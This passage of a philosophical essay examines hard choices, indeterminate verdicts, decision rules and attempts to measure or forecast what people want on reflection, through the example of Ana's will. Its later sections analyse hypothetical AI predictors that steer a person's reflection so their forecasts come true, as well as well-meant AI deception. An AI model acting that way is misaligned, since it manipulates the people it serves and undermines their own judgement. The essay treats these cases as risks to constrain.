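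Finally, the verdict may be indeterminate until Ana makes it. The claims of kin and need may be neither equal nor ranked one above the other, and more reflection may not change that. Her lawyer can still be 60 per cent confident that she will favour her family, but he is predicting the act that would create her verdict, which is no evidence that kin already come first for her. If she died tonight, he could not claim that favouring the family had a 0.6 probability of giving her what she ideally wanted. The deliberative reading correctly describes her question as open, but there is no existing answer to assign a probability to. The prospective reading can treat her future act as an event, but that doesn't help her decide either.

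All three situations may feel the same to Ana. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, tries to isolate the indeterminate kind with Sartre's story of a student who must choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Wang argues that the choice would still be hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute and how much she would suffer. If the options were exactly equal, a small increase in his contribution would settle the choice, but here it would not. Wang concludes that the difficulty comes from the values themselves. A minority of philosophers think that even such choices have a correct answer that we do not know.

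Telling Ana everything about her son and the hospital would remove her ignorance of the world, but she might still not know where her own reasoning would lead. A choice that stays hard in this test could therefore still have a fixed verdict that she has not yet worked out.

### Making a verdict instead of finding one

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that when people's existing reasons do not settle a hard choice, they can settle it themselves by creating new reasons through an act of will. On this view, kin come first for Ana because she has committed herself to her family, not because they came first all along and she discovered this after long thought.

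Wang agrees with Chang that deliberation can take someone from having no preference to having one without any new information, and calls this resolving a hard choice. Someone who instead picks, for example by tossing a coin, ends up with an option but still does not prefer it. Wang thinks picking is entirely appropriate for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. But if Sartre's student tossed a coin, he would miss the chance to redefine himself through his decision.

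Such a commitment differs from arbitrary picking mainly in what happens later. Suppose Ana has committed herself to her family, and next month her son asks for a loan while the hospital is appealing for donations. Her commitment gives her a reason to help him that a coin toss would not have given her. But she could not have used that reason to decide on the commitment in the first place, and if she had no better reason to commit to her family than to people in need, her original choice still seems arbitrary. Chang's view therefore better explains why a verdict binds Ana afterwards than why she should reach this one.

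The view also weakens the case for letting present preferences follow expected verdicts. Arntzenius compared a later self to a friend who shares your utilities and knows more than you do. But Ana learns nothing by committing herself to kin. If the commitment itself changes her values, predicting it gives her no more reason to put kin first now than predicting that she will choose Lisbon gives her to prefer Lisbon. She can still use the prediction to plan, for example by not selling the house she expects to leave to her son.

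### Whether a machine could settle it

Wang asks whether artificial agents could deal with hard choices and finds two obstacles. The first is recognising that a choice is hard. An agent that adds up its objectives with fixed weights gives every option a single score, so for any two options, either one is better or they are equal. Some systems instead list the Pareto-optimal options, those where the agent cannot do better on one objective without doing worse on another. But such a list does not show which choices are hard. If preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake served two separate objectives, both could be on the list, though nobody finds that choice difficult.

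Wang's tentative solution gives the agent several reward models, each with its own permissible weights, and has it report a hard choice whenever they disagree. Here is how some models would score Ana's options, if we treat her two rows as objectives on a common scale:

| Weight on kin | Family | Hospital | Split | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 7 | Family |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 7 | Split |
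| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 7 | Split |
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 7 | Hospital |

If the permissible weights run only from 0.4 to 0.6, some models rank the family above the hospital and others do the reverse, and a slightly larger benefit to the hospital would not make the rankings agree. But the split ranks first in every model, so the agent faces no hard choice once the split is available. If the weights run from 0.2 to 0.8, the agent faces a hard choice even with the split available. The 0.6 in this table is one acceptable way of weighing kin against need, not a chance or a credence, and Wang stresses that there need be no correct weight for the agent to be uncertain about.

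An agent that recognised a hard choice would still have to resolve it, which by Wang's definition means revising its own objectives through deliberation. Wang judges, without claiming to prove it, that no known technology lets an agent do this as people do. Some systems already modify their reward models, but within a framework that people designed for their own purposes. A more capable agent would not automatically overcome this obstacle, because the obstacle concerns where an agent's objectives come from.

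Wang mostly sets language models aside, arguing that a model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona only plays the part of someone choosing. This argument is less persuasive for models that then book the flight. Wang acknowledges that many researchers treat language models as decision-makers, but finds no study showing that the models can distinguish incommensurable options from equally good ones.

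It is also unclear whether anyone should want machines that can resolve hard choices. An agent that can change its objectives might adopt dangerous ones, and people may think that only humans should make certain trade-offs. Chang would refer hard choices to a human. Wang replies that this is not always practical, since a self-driving car cannot consult its passenger about every difficult decision about how to distribute risk. If picking at random is also unsuitable, there is some reason to build agents that can resolve such choices, though Wang does not decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

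The case for restraint is stronger for a machine that is extrapolating someone else's values. Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" in coherent extrapolated volition means that the AI should act only on the coherent parts of a person's extrapolated volition, which need not be coherent as a whole. Where there are several attractors, or stable end points, the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself". Satisficing options are good enough, even if they are not the best. An AI managing Ana's estate might put the money in a trust that could still pay either heir, and wait for her to decide. This is sensible while she is alive, but if she dies undecided, she can no longer commit to a choice, and somebody has to choose a rule for distributing the money.

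### Acting before there is a verdict

If Ana must sign today, she has to choose a rule as well. With a credence of 0.6 in an unknown verdict, she maximises expected value by choosing the split, worth 7. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* examines two other rules, for cases where no fact settles the matter. It starts from the sharpenings, the admissible ways of making an indeterminate matter precise. Under the rule Caprice, an option is permissible if and only if it is best on at least one sharpening. If K and N are the only sharpenings, Ana may leave everything to her family or everything to the hospital, but may not split the money, because the split is second best on both.

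Caprice thus forbids the compromise that maximises expected value. Williams accepts this result and gives a medical example. Doctors can give a patient an excellent but expensive treatment, a cheap and mediocre one, or none. If they do not know whether he is alive, the cheap treatment may be a reasonable hedge. If it is indeterminate whether he is alive, Caprice forbids the cheap treatment, because the expensive one is best if he counts as alive and no treatment is best if he counts as dead. Caprice has the advantage that Ana can apply it without the missing exchange rate, because she never has to compare a gain under K with a gain under N.

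The other rule, Randomize, adds that she should choose at random, with chances that match the proportion of sharpenings on each side. If 60 per cent favour the family, she should choose the family with a chance of 0.6. Here the number has yet another meaning, because it is the objective chance that she will choose the family, not the probability that this choice is correct.

Choosing at random is different from handing the decision to a random device. The will that depends on an urn was worth 6 under K and 4 under N, so it is best on neither sharpening, and Caprice forbids it. Ana has to choose a side herself, without having settled beforehand which it will be. Someone who draws a ball has not taken a side, so she has nothing to guide her next decision. This explains a result that may seem odd, since the urn gives each heir the same chance.

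Ana's next decision matters because choices that are each permissible can be bad together. Suppose her current will favours the hospital. On Monday she pays a fee to change it in favour of her family, which is right under K, and on Tuesday she pays another to change it back, which is right under N. She ends up with the same will and two fees poorer, whichever verdict we use. Williams therefore proposes that each action eliminates the sharpenings that would have forbidden it. Once Ana has acted on K, she must not pay to change the will back.

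The philosopher Adam Elga found a further problem. Suppose someone offers Ana a payment, worth 0.1 to her, to put off her choice between the family and the hospital for five minutes. She should obviously accept. But she knows that she will then choose at random, with a chance of 0.6 for the family. Under K, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.1 = 6.1, less than the 10 she would get by choosing the family now. Under N, it is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 = 4.1, again less than 10. Waiting is best on neither sharpening, so Caprice forbids her to accept the payment.

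One of Williams's replies is to assess whole plans. Under K, the best plan is to take the payment and then choose the family, and under N it is to take the payment and then choose the hospital, so both begin with waiting. He is also attracted to a more ambitious reply, on which Ana forms a real belief when she acts, though on arbitrary grounds. Each sharpening then includes the assumption that she will act rationally by its own standards. Under K she is certain to choose the family in five minutes, and waiting is worth 10.1. The drawback is that she must be certain, under K, of a choice that she knows has only a 0.6 chance of happening. This "mind-making" resembles Chang's commitment, except that for Williams the resulting judgement is groundless.

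On either reply, waiting to reflect is worth much less than when the verdict was unknown. Under K, Ana gets 10 whether she chooses the family today or next month. She doesn't gain the 3 points by waiting, because they came from finding out which verdict was hers and here there is nothing to find out.

In *Credal Dilemmas*, Moss defends permissive rules for people with imprecise credences, against Elga's claim that rational credences are always sharp. She argues that a decision theory for such people should mirror the one for people in moral dilemmas. When people with imprecise credences have to act, they identify with one of the precise credences their state of mind leaves open. Suppose Ana's credence in K is imprecise, ranging from 0.2 to 0.8. Given the expected values in the table of weights above, she could identify with 0.8 and choose the family, with 0.6 and split the money, or with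 0.2 and choose the hospital. If her credence ranged from 0.4 to 0.6, only the split would be permissible.

The contrast with Caprice arises because each of Moss's precise credences still averages over K and N, whereas each sharpening is just one of them. This contrast depends on which sharpenings we admit. Williams refuses to add mixtures of sharpenings automatically. That is reasonable when the question is whether a patient is alive, but less so when it is how much kin and need matter, since "both matter about equally" is as natural an answer as either extreme. If every weight on kin from 0 to 1 is a sharpening, and all are on a common scale, the split is best for weights between 0.3 and 0.7. Caprice then permits all three wills, and if the weights count equally, Randomize gives the split a chance of 0.4.

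Another reason to doubt a strict ban on compromise is that Ana, like MacAskill and colleagues' Sophie, may not know whether her verdict is unknown or indeterminate. It would be strange if she had to find out before choosing a decision rule. If the verdict is unknown, she should split the money under expected value, but if it is indeterminate, she may not split it under Caprice with only K and N as sharpenings. She can reasonably sign the split unless she has good reason to think that only K or N could settle the question.

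## Measuring and predicting what people decide on reflection

So far, we have assumed Ana's 0.6. To apply the deliberative reading to a real person, somebody has to estimate the probability. Economists have asked people how sure they are of their own choices, and have watched them revise choices that conflict with their principles. A machine might instead predict where a person's reflection would end.

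### How sure people are of their own choices

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked people a question close to the one we want to ask Ana. In one experiment, 500 online participants each valued six lotteries. For example, a participant might see a lottery with a 25 per cent chance of paying $20 and otherwise nothing, and type in the certain payment she considered equally good. If she typed $4, she was then asked how certain she was that she actually valued the lottery at between $3.50 and $4.50. If she answered 70 per cent, her cognitive uncertainty was 30 per cent. Enke and Graeber use this term for a person's doubt about which decision would maximise her own expected utility.

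Participants reported some doubt about more than 80 per cent of their decisions about lotteries. Another 500 people estimated probabilities, such as the chance that a red ball had come from one bag rather than another, and reported doubt about more than 90 per cent of their estimates. Standard economic models leave out this doubt. People in them may regret a bet they lose, but they never wonder whether they were right to place it. The reports seem to measure something real, because people who were less certain also gave more variable answers when they met the same problem again. Since people state their doubts after choosing, even Levi and Spohn could accept them.

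Doubt also affects the answers themselves. Less certain participants responded less to the probabilities in front of them, and their answers lay closer to the middle of the scale. Enke and Graeber model an answer as

answer = λs + (1 − λ)d,

where s is what the person's deliberation suggests, d is what she would say without thinking, and λ is higher the more precise her deliberation is. Suppose that for Ana d is 0.5 and λ is 0.8. When she says that she is indifferent at 0.7, her deliberation suggests 0.75, since 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. The split is then worth 7.5 to her, not 7. If her stated credence in K works in the same way, the 0.6 should be 0.625. The experiments concerned money and probabilities, so nobody knows whether the same correction applies to the claims of kin and need. But they are a reason not to take an undecided person's numbers at face value.

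The measure also combines several kinds of doubt. A participant may not know her own tastes, or may know them and struggle with the arithmetic. Enke and Graeber raised people's uncertainty just by writing the probabilities as algebraic expressions, and a calculator would remove this doubt without any reflection on values. Their experiments show that people have doubts that reflection might settle, but they did not test whether it would by asking participants to think for longer and answer again.

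### Choices that people take back

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave people a chance to reconsider. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first decided which of several general rules they wanted their choices to follow. They then made 33 choices between lotteries. Finally, they saw every case in which they had broken a rule they had chosen, and could change the rule, the choices, both or neither.

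If someone chose the transitivity rule and then preferred A to B and B to C, the experimenters could automatically give her A over C, whereas someone who rejected the rule would make that choice herself. To test whether people would accept anything that sounded like a rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each one, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A".

| Rule | What it requires | Chose the rule | Chose its opposite | Broke the rule, of those who chose it |
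|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Choose a lottery that has better odds of beating any given sum | 90% | 9% | 85% |
| Consistency | Having chosen A over B, always do so | 85% | 5% | 46% |
| Transitivity | Having chosen A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 83% | 11% | 43% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Having chosen A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B | 83% | 12% | 38% |
| Independence | Having chosen A over B, keep to this after mixing each with the same C | 83% | 14% | 75% |
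| Branch independence | Keep to a choice between two mixtures if the part they share changes | 82% | 15% | 24% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck picked questions that people tend to get wrong and asked more questions about some rules than others, so the last column does not show which rules are hardest to follow. Choosing a rule made little difference to whether people followed it. People broke a rule 30 per cent of the time if they had chosen it and 24 per cent of the time if they had not, a difference that could easily be chance.

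When people saw the conflicts, they changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases and gave up the rule in 13 per cent. In 37 per cent they kept their choices but still said they wanted to follow the rule. The changed choices give some support to the view that violations of decision theory's axioms are errors that reflection would correct. But over a third of the conflicts remained even though people could see both the rule and their choices.

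People could agree on every rule and still disagree about what to choose. In one of Nielsen and Rehbeck's examples, three lotteries offer a 20 per cent chance of $10 (black), a 40 per cent chance of $6 (grey) and a 20 per cent chance of $7 (white). Someone chooses black from all three, but grey when only black and grey are available. She can repair this by choosing black both times or grey both times. Two people who start with the same inconsistency could therefore end up with opposite but consistent preferences. Ana's two rows also each satisfy every rule in the table, so a reflection procedure that only removed inconsistencies could not determine a choice between K and N.

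The reflection was also brief, and people considered each conflict separately, so repairing one could create another. They may also have taken the final stage as a correction, despite its neutral wording. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes such experiments as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching". In a shorter online experiment on independence, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people with lower scores on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to bring their choices into line with the axiom, and that people who did so did it very quickly. The speed might reflect a strong preference for consistency, as Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest, but people might also have been doing what they thought the experimenters wanted.

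### Choices that no ranking explains

A person who leaves a conflict unresolved may have no complete ranking to discover. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, devised a test for this. Participants look at two shapes and bet on which is larger. They can pick a bet or let chance choose, setting the probability of each bet themselves. For each bet, they also state what known chance of winning the same prize would be equally good. They may give a range instead of a single number. If a lottery's chance of winning falls inside that range, they receive either the bet or the lottery, with equal probability.

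Someone who is 60 per cent confident that the left shape is larger should answer 0.6 for the left bet and 0.4 for the right. She should choose between the bets at random only if both answers are 0.5. People who dislike uncertainty might answer differently to hedge, so the test has to rely on answers that hedging cannot explain. Halevy and colleagues give the example of someone who states a range from 0.45 to 0.55 for both bets and then tosses a coin to choose between them.

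No complete ranking that favours hedging and prefers a higher chance of winning fits her answers. A lottery with a 0.54 chance of winning lies inside her range for the left bet, so she considers an even chance of the left bet or the lottery at least as good as the lottery alone. The same is true of the right bet. If she likes hedging, she should also find an even mixture of these two arrangements at least as good as the lottery. But exactly one of the two bets will win, so the mixture has a 0.25 + 0.27 = 0.52 chance of winning, which is worse than 0.54.

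Many of the participants' choices fitted ordinary expected utility, but those that did not were often incompatible even with the very general class of rankings that Halevy and colleagues tested. People tended to take longer in rounds where they gave a range, so carelessness is not a good explanation for the ranges, and they had not settled on a single number despite the extra time.

The test detects unclear beliefs, not unclear values, because participants all want the prize and are unsure only which bet will win it. It therefore does not show whether someone like Ana has a complete ranking of her values. But it does show that people can behave as if they had no ranking even when a correct answer exists, since one of the shapes is larger and somebody with a ruler could find out which. Ana's failure to rank the family and the hospital would therefore not prove that her verdict is indeterminate.

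### Decisions that people would rather not deliberate about

Before he proposed to Emma Wedgwood, Charles Darwin listed the reasons for and against marriage. Oktar and Lombrozo (2022), in *Deciding to be authentic*, use his list to introduce a problem for equating a person's real preferences with her considered ones. Many people would think such a list is the right way to choose a medical treatment but the wrong way to choose a wife.

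In the first of five preregistered experiments, with 654 participants, people thought that some kinds of decision should rest on intuition and others on deliberation, and these views predicted how they said they would choose. The second experiment, with 555 participants, examined what people infer about someone who decides by intuition or by deliberation. Participants drew conclusions about both the person's commitment and her authenticity, meaning how well the choice reflects her true self. But only the judgements of authenticity varied across kinds of decision in the same way as the views about intuition in the first experiment.

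A third experiment, with 631 people, replicated these results and tested other explanations, such as that people call a decision authentic merely because they think it is good. In the last two experiments, with 177 and 526 people, Oktar and Lombrozo varied how important it was to be authentic. This changed how much participants thought the decision should rest on intuition and how much they endorsed taking advice from an expert or an algorithm.

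The experiments show what people believe about the true self, not whether it exists or whether intuition expresses it better, and Oktar and Lombrozo take no position on either question. Still, a model of idealised preferences is meant to represent the person's own view, and many people would not accept the deliberated answer as theirs in every area of life. Ana may think that a gift to her son should come from affection, and that it would be a different and worse gift if she decided on it by weighing claims for a month. A defender of the model could reply that Ana might conclude, after careful thought, that she should follow her feelings. But then reflection would only settle which procedure to use, and her credence should be about what she would feel, not what she would conclude from arguments.

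### Forecasts by machine

Nobody can put every person through months of reflection to find out what they would want. A machine could learn to predict the results from enough examples of considered judgements, but these are slow and expensive to collect. A 2018 project on predicting human deliberative judgements tried to make up for the shortage by using people's quick answers to help predict their considered ones.

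Language models have much more material to draw on, because they learn from what people have written, including many accounts of how someone changed her mind. If we asked a model that has learned only to continue text what Ana would want after careful thought, it would predict the text likely to follow our question, which may be a fluent story about a woman like Ana. The prediction may be well informed where thousands of people have described how they came to write their wills. But nobody has written down the result of an ideal reflection, so to predict that, the model can draw only on speculation and fiction.

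Further training on human approval adds another bias. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that people reward agreement more consistently than correction, and that raters without expertise take fluency and confidence as signs of quality. A model trained this way might forecast that reflection would confirm whatever Ana already believes. Kazeev and Phan call for methods that let a system learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences. A forecast of those preferences would still be hard to check, because we can compare it only with what Ana actually decides.

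### One-step hypotheticals

Stuart Armstrong suggests forecasting much less. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, he observes that a person has few of her preferences in mind at any moment, though she could easily recall many others if asked. A hypothetical, in his sense, is a short event that would make her think of some situation and judge it, such as a friend's question or something she notices on television. Her judgement counts even if she doesn't express it.

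Armstrong imagines a complete record of the judgement each possible event would produce if it were the first such event in a short period, such as a week. Nobody could test a person on so many events, so the AI would have to estimate the record. He keeps the events short and allows only the first so that the AI learns the person's values without changing them.

One-step hypotheticals present a person with a problem that is new to her. Armstrong's examples include unfamiliar philosophical thought experiments and the question of whether Neanderthals should have human rights if somebody discovered a living tribe. He calls such hypotheticals the first tentative step of Yudkowsky's extrapolation. The question for the AI is only how she would react to the new problem, not what she would think if she were cleverer.

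He expects the answers to contradict each other more often than answers to familiar questions do, because they depend on wording and timing. Ana might side with the family if a friend asked whether she could disinherit her own son, but with the hospital if the friend asked whether her son needed a second house more than a sick child needed treatment. One reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people into choices that they later defend to stay consistent. Armstrong answered that they do a bit of both, but that later rationalising is not a concern here because the AI would not put most of the questions to anyone.

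This is an advantage over a long extrapolation, in which small errors and the effects of arbitrary ordering can build up. But the estimates are not the probability that the deliberative reading refers to. If Ana would side with her family in 60 of 100 hypothetical conversations, the 0.6 is a frequency of first reactions to a particular set of questions. A different set would give a different frequency, and we could not infer from either where she would end up after comparing the questions with each other.

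### When the forecaster can influence the verdict

An AI that predicts Ana's verdict can also make the prediction come true if it acts on the prediction or talks to her while she reflects. If it only studied her from a distance, it would not affect her verdict, just as a weather forecaster does not affect the rain.

An AI can influence someone's verdict without intending to manipulate them. In the earlier example, Ana concludes K with a probability of 0.7 if she starts with her son's letters and 0.5 if she starts by visiting the hospital. Suppose developers reward an AI for predicting her verdict correctly, and the AI also chooses which she does first. It can be right 70 per cent of the time by showing her the letters first and predicting K, but no more than half the time if she visits the hospital first. The reward therefore favours showing her the letters first, although everything in them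 is true and nobody has told the AI to favour her family.

Telling her the forecast could have a stronger effect. If Ana trusted the AI enough to conclude K with a probability of 0.9 whenever it predicted K, and N with a probability of 0.8 whenever it predicted N, then either prediction would probably come true, and we could not tell from its good record what she would have concluded by herself. To find that out, we would have to seal the forecasts and keep the AI away from the people whose verdicts it predicts, which we cannot do if the AI is supposed to help them reflect.

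The least decided people are probably the most open to this influence. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* (2021), Enke and Graeber report that when experts advised more patience, people who worried about getting the decision wrong were twice as likely to take the advice. Making a choice can also change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research in which people come to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their earlier preferences were weak or uncertain. If an AI persuaded an undecided Ana to sign a provisional will for her family, signing it might make her more likely to conclude K.

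### Limits on changing what people want

Kanwal and Tran model an AI whose actions can change a person's preferences. At each time t, the model includes the state of the world, the person's preferences θₜ and her beliefs. The AI's action and the way it presents information affect all three at the next step. The AI can therefore do well by changing what the person wants, so Kanwal and Tran propose constraints on how it may change her preferences.

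One constraint is reflective endorsement. At the final time T, the person judges the whole course of events by the preferences θ_T she then has, and her dissatisfaction must be below a fixed limit. This rules out flattering Ana into a will that she would later regret. But later approval is weak evidence when the AI has produced the standard she judges by. An AI that made Ana completely devoted to her family would pass easily, because she would be delighted with the result.

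They therefore add a constraint on influence. If π is the AI's way of acting and π₀ is some baseline for comparison, the influence at time t is

Δ(t) = the distance between the average θₜ under π and the average θₜ under π₀.

The sum of these distances over the whole period must not exceed a budget B, and no single distance may exceed a set maximum. Let θₜ be the weight Ana gives to kin, and suppose it would average 0.6 throughout without the AI. If it averaged 0.65, 0.7 and 0.8 over three weeks with the AI's help, the distances would be 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Their sum is 0.35, so the AI could not help her in this way under a budget of 0.3.

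The calculation depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran say it might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in others, so an AI that influenced Ana exactly as much as her lawyer would have might count as having no influence. Averages can also miss influence. The pill that made Ana put kin first with a probability of 0.6, and need first otherwise, would leave the average weight on kin at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. By this measure the pill has no influence, although it determines her verdict. A better measure would compare how she reaches each possible outcome, as well as the average.

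Kanwal and Tran offer their formulas as a starting point and leave the distances and limits open. They also explain the drawback of a stricter rule that Micah Carroll and colleagues considered, which would allow an AI to act only if the result was at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always passes this test, so an AI that followed the rule would often do nothing. Two of Kanwal and Tran's other proposals seem more useful for Ana. The AI should not make her factual beliefs less accurate, and it should do more to keep her options open when it is less certain about what she wants. An AI that followed the second proposal would have a reason not to press her for an early signature.

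Kazeev and Phan would make an AI depend less on forecasts of what people want. Its objective would be competence, and it could not sacrifice factual accuracy, honesty or lawfulness for better results. They argue that we can check each of these against something other than people's wishes, as we check a prediction against the facts. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the standard is what people would want, so an AI that concluded that idealised humanity approved of some well-meant deception would deceive people. Kazeev and Phan's constraints would forbid this whatever anyone wanted. They defend the constraints partly by claiming that people aspire to them when they reflect on the AI they would like to have. Their argument therefore also relies on a claim about reflection, but a general one that requires no forecast for each person.

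Under these constraints, an AI could not invent a letter from Ana's son to make its forecast of K come true. It would also have no view of its own about who should inherit, because Kazeev and Phan leave such trade-offs between values to the people concerned. But they allow an honest AI some freedom in framing, emphasis and the staging of information, as a doctor has with a patient. Staging includes whether Ana reads the letters before or after she visits the hospital, and that order changes the probability of K from 0.5 to 0.7.
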